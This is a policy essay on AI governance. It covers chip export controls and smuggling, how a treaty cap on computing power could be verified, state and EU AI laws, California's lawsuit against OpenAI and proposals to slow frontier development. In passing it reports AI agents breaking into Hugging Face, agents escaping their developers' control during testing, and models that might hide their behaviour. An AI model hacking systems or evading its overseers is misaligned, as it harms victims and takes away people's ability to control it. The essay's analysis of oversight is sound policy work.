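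Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement. The rule took effect the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the disagreement over chips as unresolved. Yet on 24 November China agreed to leave its limits on gallium, germanium and antimony suspended until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The United States tightened a control during a truce, and China did not carry out its threat in the following week. China may be waiting, because the wider trade truce runs out on 10 January.

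### Smuggled chips and slow enforcement

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the middle estimate for 2024 alone.

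A newer estimate is much higher. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, calculates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be roughly a million H100s. Newer chips use more power but also do more work, so the number of those would be smaller. This is one firm's estimate, and the firm sells research to the industry, but even if the figure were three times too high, the controls would have leaked badly.

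Enforcement was slow even when officials had a suspect. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the export office, and that the department delayed for months a proposal to blacklist Megaspeed. Although the law had not changed since the investigation began, the department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies only on 23 November 2026, after the scandal had become public.

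Rhodium Group also estimated that if the United States stopped smuggling and unregulated remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, its lead in computing power over Chinese firms in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. If American capacity is about the same in both cases, these measures would roughly halve the computing power available to Chinese firms. By 2030 the ratio with these measures in place could be anywhere from 5 to 17, depending mostly on how many chips China can make itself.

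### Are hardware rules sturdier than promises?

People who favor compute controls are partly right when they argue that the controls don't rely on anybody's good intentions. Customs officers can seize a chip without China's consent, and a court can imprison a smuggler, whereas nobody could compel Anthropic to keep its promise to pause. The central restriction of October 2022 has also stayed in force through a change of president and a trade war. Nvidia's B200, which has a total processing performance of about 36,000, is too powerful to qualify under the January policy, so applications to sell it to China still face a presumption of denial.

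But the newer rules did not last long. The affiliates rule lasted six weeks and the H20 requirement about fourteen weeks, while the Diffusion Rule never came into operation. Anthropic's voluntary promise to pause lasted 29 months, but it was easier to keep, because it never required a costly pause in that time, while the export controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars almost at once. Still, legal force did not make these rules last, because it binds exporters, and it was the government that decided to loosen them.

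The target of a control can also retaliate, whereas a company's rivals normally can't retaliate against it for keeping a safety promise. China made the affiliates rule expensive for American manufacturers within days. A government also doesn't risk losing future cooperation by dropping a unilateral control, so its only reason to keep one is its own judgment that the control does more good than harm. When another country can increase that harm at will, the control becomes something to bargain with.

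A statute would be harder to trade away, because the president would need Congress to change it, but it would solve little if it left licensing to the president's discretion. Members of Congress have proposed several, including the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that the Republican congressman Michael McCaul expects support from both parties for chip legislation in the next Congress.

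These weaknesses also matter for company promises. Rhodium Group summarizes an argument, which it associates with Anthropic, that American developers can slow down only if controls also slow China. A developer that relied on this argument would depend on controls that its government might trade for rare earths at short notice.

### Checking a mutual cap

A mutual cap would require each government to find the other's chips. The usual proposals begin with a register, in which factories would record each chip's serial number and owners would report every sale, move and retirement. This would be fairly easy at TSMC, but China's own factories would also have to admit inspectors, and somebody would have to trace the millions of chips sold before the register began.

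Inspectors could then check the register by sampling. If 2% of the registered chips were missing, a random sample of 150 would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time. If only 0.1% were missing, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. Neither check would be much work for a large agency, but neither would find chips that were never registered.

The number of unseen chips the parties can tolerate depends on the cap. The table assumes a country with the equivalent of 3 million H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

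| Largest permitted training run (operations) | Hidden H100s that could reach it within a year | Share of the country's chips | Power they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 79 | 0.003% | 0.1 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 790 | 0.03% | 1 megawatt |
| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 0.3% | 11 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 2.6% | 110 megawatts |

Satellites can photograph the large power lines and cooling equipment that a 110-megawatt site needs, but a one-megawatt site could be inside an ordinary warehouse. A high cap is therefore much easier to verify, though it permits more dangerous models. The limit of 10²⁴ in the treaty proposal would require almost perfect accounting of chips. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, American officials lost track of thousands of times as many chips as it would take to break that limit.

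That comparison makes a treaty look somewhat worse than it should, since American officials had no inspectors in China and Chinese buyers had strong reasons to evade a rule aimed at them. But a state that wanted to cheat could hide chips far more skillfully than a smuggler could.

Measures built into the chips could help enforce controls. A trusted server can send a chip a coded question and time the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This would catch a chip that had left Malaysia for Shanghai, but not one in Malaysia that a Chinese company was using over the internet. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should also save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors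 could compare these with the training runs the owner has declared.

Both sides would have to trust the design of those features. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including possible tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A jointly designed system with published plans might overcome this suspicion, though engineers would need years to develop and install it.

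### If one side expelled the inspectors

North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, so other governments had almost four years to respond. With AI, they might have only weeks. A country with a million declared H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about three days and a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about a month. Preparing for such a run would take longer in practice, and chips at scattered sites can't easily work on one model, but the hardware would already be in place.

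The other side could restart its own training just as quickly, so a country that cheated would gain only a short lead, which makes cheating less tempting. But if both countries stay ready to race within a week, a misunderstanding could end the agreement just as fast.

Misunderstandings would be likely, because a government might expel inspectors for fear that they were spies or were choosing targets for an attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country intends to race, and that it would certainly expel inspectors if it did. In calm times, an innocent country might expel them only 1% of the time, so an expulsion would raise the chance that the country intends to race to about 92%. In a war scare, an innocent country might expel them half the time, so an expulsion would raise that chance to only about 18%. Expulsions would therefore be hardest to interpret when the other side was most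 afraid.

If chips stopped working unless both governments renewed their permits every month, a country that expelled inspectors would soon lose the use of its declared chips, which would lengthen the warning time. But each government could then shut down the other's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories, and few governments would accept that during a dispute over Taiwan.

A more modest option is an escape clause that lets a government close a few named sites to visitors for 30 days while power metering and chip reporting continue. The parties would have to match the clause's terms to the cap. A closed site with 20,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, which would exceed a cap of 10²⁵ but fall well below one of 10²⁶.

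## How far the eurozone comparison carries over, and what could back AI commitments

A chip cap, a company's scaling policy and the eurozone's deficit limit can all fail when a party finds them too burdensome to keep. But the eurozone's members shared a currency that was ruinous to leave and had a central bank that could make it easier to stay. AI commitments have no close equivalent of the shared currency or the central bank.

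| Eurozone | Nearest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit and debt limits | Capability thresholds in company policies | Each company writes, measures and can rewrite its own |
| Member governments | Leading developers, with the US and Chinese governments behind them | They are rivals, and new ones can enter without joining anything |
| Leaving the euro | Dropping a promise | It costs some reputation, but no company has lost its business by doing it |
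| European Central Bank (ECB) | None | Nobody can lower the cost of restraint for everyone at once |
| Court of Justice | National and state courts | No court has authority over all the developers |
| Common borrowing | None | Nobody compensates a developer for pausing |

France and Germany faced almost no consequences for breaking the eurozone's budget rules in 2003. Members repaired the system after 2009 because they needed to keep the euro. AI developers have made promises that resemble the budget rules, but they share no asset like the euro that they would all make sacrifices to save.

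### Does AI meet the conditions for failing forward?

| Condition | American developers | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Known gap | Yes, since critics had long objected that companies judge themselves | Yes, since neither government has defined an AI incident |
| Intense crisis | Partly, as the 2026 break-ins affected several companies but threatened none of them | Not yet |
| Costly break-up | No | No, as ending the talks would cost little |
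| No easy substitute | No, as a company can rewrite its policy | No, as each can rely on its own technology |
| Capable center | Weak, as outside evaluators can report but not give orders | No |
| Consent | Partly, as three states have passed laws but the president opposes strong regulation | Doubtful, as each suspects the other of seeking an advantage |

Given these answers, the thesis doesn't predict that crises will deepen AI commitments. Some commitments did deepen in autumn 2026, when OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet and two companies let in embedded evaluators. But the companies gave up fairly little to make those repairs, and the conditions matter most when a repair requires a large sacrifice.

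The cost of a break-up is the hardest condition to judge, because an AI catastrophe could cost far more than the end of the euro, but a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a catastrophe would do $20 trillion of damage and wipe out a developer worth $1 trillion. A safeguard that lowers the risk by one percentage point is worth $200 billion to society but only $10 billion to the developer's owners. If it costs $50 billion, owners who care only about money will refuse it, even if they agree about the danger. This example understates the caution of people who run AI companies, since they also want to stay alive, but the gap is large.

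### Could anyone play the central bank's part?

The absence of a rescuer in calm times does not prove that none will appear in a crisis. In 2009 nobody had made the ECB responsible for backing government bonds, and it took on that role only when the euro was in danger. Several bodies might unexpectedly back AI commitments in the same way, including the US government, which controls chip exports, and the few firms that make the chips or rent them out.

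What such a body could do depends on why developers are racing. The ECB's pledge worked for Spain because each lender mainly feared that the others would panic. Some developers may likewise be willing to slow down but expect that their rivals won't. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both racing and restraint are stable, a trusted report that every leading company had slowed down might be enough to keep them from racing. Evaluators inside each company could provide it if they were free to report the same day.

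A developer that has already fallen behind is more like Greece. It would gain by racing even if it knew everyone else had stopped, so it must be compensated or compelled to stop, and reassurance will not help. The two kinds of developer are also hard to tell apart, since both will say their rivals leave them no choice.

### Harm that cannot be repaired, and reform that comes too late

Failing forward requires surviving several crises. If each AI crisis had a 5% chance of doing irreparable damage, the chance of getting through five without such damage would be about 77%. The best hope for learning through crises is that small accidents come first, as the break-ins of 2026 did, and prompt repairs before anyone is badly hurt. But accidents may not arrive in order of size, and a model that can hide its behavior may give no early warning.

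Speed is a separate problem. Almost three years passed between Greece's announcement of its true deficit and the ECB's unlimited pledge. If developers produce a stronger model every two months, they would produce about 17 in that time. Companies can move much faster than the eurozone's 17 finance ministries, and OpenAI replaced its failed containment rules within weeks. Legislatures can also let an agency tighten a rule without a new vote, but they are still slow to create the agency.

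### What the law adds to a company's own policy

In the repeated-game model, a party keeps its promise if the gain from breaking it is no more than the value of future cooperation. A fine reduces the gain. If a company expects to pay a fine F with probability p, the condition becomes

g − pF ≤ V.

California's SB 53 was the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI, according to Brookings. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act and its code of practice.

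| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Company's own framework | Must publish it and comply with it | Must publish it and comply with it | Code signatories must send it to the AI Office and apply it |
| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
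| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes, from the EU market |

In California, all frontier developers must report critical incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, so the $1 million fine alone will not stop a company that expects to gain weeks on a rival. The EU can fine a company with $40 billion in turnover up to $1.2 billion. If breaking a rule would earn that company $800 million, the fine deters it only if it thinks it has more than a two-thirds chance of paying in full.

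The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company to "comply with" its published framework. This is the most useful part of the act because it lets a court enforce the company's plan. The act also forbids materially false statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. But the company still decides what to promise, and it can lawfully weaken a rule instead of breaking it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the act doesn't define the "material modification" that a company must publish and justify.

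Another weakness is that companies have 30 days to publish a change, so a company could loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Legislators could apply Kydland and Prescott's advice by letting companies tighten a rule immediately but making any loosening wait, perhaps until 90 days after publication. The delay would give outsiders time to object and make it hard to loosen rules in the middle of a race.

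Like OpenAI, Anthropic has separated its legal duties from its larger ambitions. Williams and Freund note that it wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its scaling policy, to meet its statutory obligations.

The EU code goes further, because its signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, although they set and justify the criteria themselves. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand changes to a model or remove it from the market. These powers are the closest thing AI has to a public backstop. Meta refused to sign the code, though the act still binds it. It is much harder for the Commission to regulate a model that an American company keeps inside its own laboratory. No fine on a model provider appears to be public so far.

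### California sues OpenAI

California had a frontier AI law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the law did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. Three of the act's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm, and it sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists serious-incident reporting among the things California still has to strengthen.

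The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation anyway. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to comply with its own policies, admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and withheld details from investigators.

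Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has been open about its efforts to fix the problem. No court has ruled on the allegations.

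If California wins, laws that weren't written for AI could give a company's safety promises legal force, even when those promises sit outside its compliance framework. But companies might then promise less, since a developer that says nothing about its safeguards can't easily mislead anyone about them. To avoid this, the law has to set a minimum that applies regardless of what companies promise.

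AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument for the early years, but it gets weaker as evidence of danger accumulates, and transparency laws are supposed to produce that evidence.

### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law with five parts:

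1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test the models.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access.
4. A speed limit would restrict the use of new models to build their successors.
5. The pace of development would depend on safety, so that more capable models could not go ahead without matching improvements in safeguards.

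The government could block releases, training or internal use under a defined procedure. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with the last two points.

The speed limit is the most original part. Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. He proposes this instead of a list of allowed uses. AI already helps to build AI by, for example, writing code that filters training data, and nobody proposes to prohibit this. At the other extreme, a model might design its successor, which designs the next, without any person understanding the process. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

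This would directly reduce the gain from defecting. A developer with a sudden breakthrough could sell the new model or use it for safety research, but it could not immediately use its lead to get further ahead. Its rivals would have two or three months to respond before the advantage began to compound, so they would have less reason to panic. An evaluator can also check a date and a list of the models researchers use more easily than a judgment about acceptable risk.

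A company might get around the rule by making several small improvements. If only improvements of at least 10% counted as significant, four improvements of 9% would make a model 41% better without any wait. To prevent this, regulators would have to measure progress from the last model that completed its waiting period. They would also have to decide what counts as improving capabilities, since a better coding assistant speeds up both safety research and capability research.

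Critics of regulation can reasonably object that a wait would delay benefits and help China, which would not have to wait. Lifland expects the proposed wait to delay full automation of AI research by two months, a third of the six-month American lead assumed in the earlier calculation. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take precautions and has other ways to slow China. Those other ways are uncertain, as the argument over chips shows.

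If a safety law lets officials block a model, a future administration could also use it against a company it dislikes. The Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits. Amodei asks for a defined procedure to guard against such abuse. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he thinks that is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. He seems right, provided courts can review the decisions quickly.

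Lifland mainly objects that the plan is too mild. He expects the waiting period to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, even on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027. He would make the wait longer, and he also prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because the fifth principle depends on judging whether safeguards are good enough. Mowshowitz doubts the plan's premise that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

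Other critics ask why anyone should accept the plan from Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after Amodei's first essay on the subject, agreed that commercial pressure makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. A leading company often gains from rules that keep its rivals behind it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not see the plan as a great sacrifice. The objection is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, but it doesn't make a waiting period a bad rule.

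### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Companies could, without waiting for legislation, sign a contract that commits each of them to wait 60 days. This would be legally risky because American antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can collect three times their losses. A good motive is unlikely to excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures.

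The first test came almost at once. On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, responded favorably the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide.

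The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and four executives praising an idea in public may not amount to one. A company that decides on its own to slow down breaks no antitrust law. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, which the law generally protects. Their lead lawyer presented the case as a defense of safety, arguing that private deals between powerful companies should not control safety. Even a weak suit could discourage the companies from settling the details that would make a joint slowdown credible, such as dates, exceptions and inspections.

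Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but said that safety work need not wait for an exemption or a law. Both can be right, because companies can share test methods and warnings at little legal risk, while an agreement on how fast to build is much closer to what antitrust law prohibits.

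Companies could use a formal exemption to delay cheaper products or shut out a newcomer in the name of safety. Regulators could instead publish guidance on what they will tolerate, but private plaintiffs could still sue. A statutory waiting period would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law are not making a deal with each other.

Antitrust law also blocks the closest equivalent to the eurozone's common borrowing, which would be a fund set up by developers to compensate any member that paused for safety. The fund would reduce what a developer gains by not pausing, but paying a competitor to stay out of the market is a classic antitrust violation. Only a government could safely run such a fund, and taxpayers may object to paying rich companies to hold back products that are too dangerous to sell.

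### How nuclear operators learned to inspect each other

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but every nuclear utility in the country realized that one badly run plant could end the industry. Nine months later, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

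INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other utilities, who can recognize a badly run control room. They watch the staff at work for about two weeks and grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the assembled chief executives at an annual meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing.

Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and takes the grades into account when setting its charges. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires every operator to help pay if the cost of a serious accident at any American plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. Each operator's share is now about $158 million per reactor, which gives it a direct financial reason to care how other operators run their plants.

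None of this was enough at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO had criticized its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that the company's approach to running reactors had not changed, and the company's top executives soon left. The private inspectors had understood the problem earlier, but the owners acted only after the regulator closed the plant.

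American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, largely because they broke down less. INPO wasn't the only reason for the improvement, since the regulator also tightened its rules and better operators bought struggling plants. INPO and the regulator both missed corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

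This is a clear case of self-regulation that deepened after a crisis, but it meets the conditions that AI mostly does not. Utilities could not move their plants, they needed a licence to run them, and the regulator already existed.

| What supports the nuclear operators | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who visit every plant and grade it on one scale | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, with different terms and no common grades |
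| Shared insurance and a shared bill for accidents | None |
| A national regulator that can close a plant | None in the United States, though the European Commission can withdraw a model from its market |
| Little competition, since most utilities were regional monopolies | Direct competition for customers, staff and investors |

The lack of competition between utilities may matter as much as the regulator. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to run a pump, but an AI company that shows its training methods to a rival's engineers could lose its lead. AI companies therefore need independent inspectors rather than peers, a role METR roughly fills. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety body, shares information but does not inspect or grade its members.

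Shared insurance would be easier to copy. Suppose each of five developers had to pay 10% of the damage from any accident at another. A $1 billion accident would cost each of the other four $100 million, so all of them would want to know beforehand how well their rivals contained their models. Congress would probably have to require them to take part, since the safest company has the least reason to join. No pool could cover a catastrophe, which might cost more than all five companies are worth. Somebody therefore has to be able to order a shutdown before such an accident, as at Peach Bottom.
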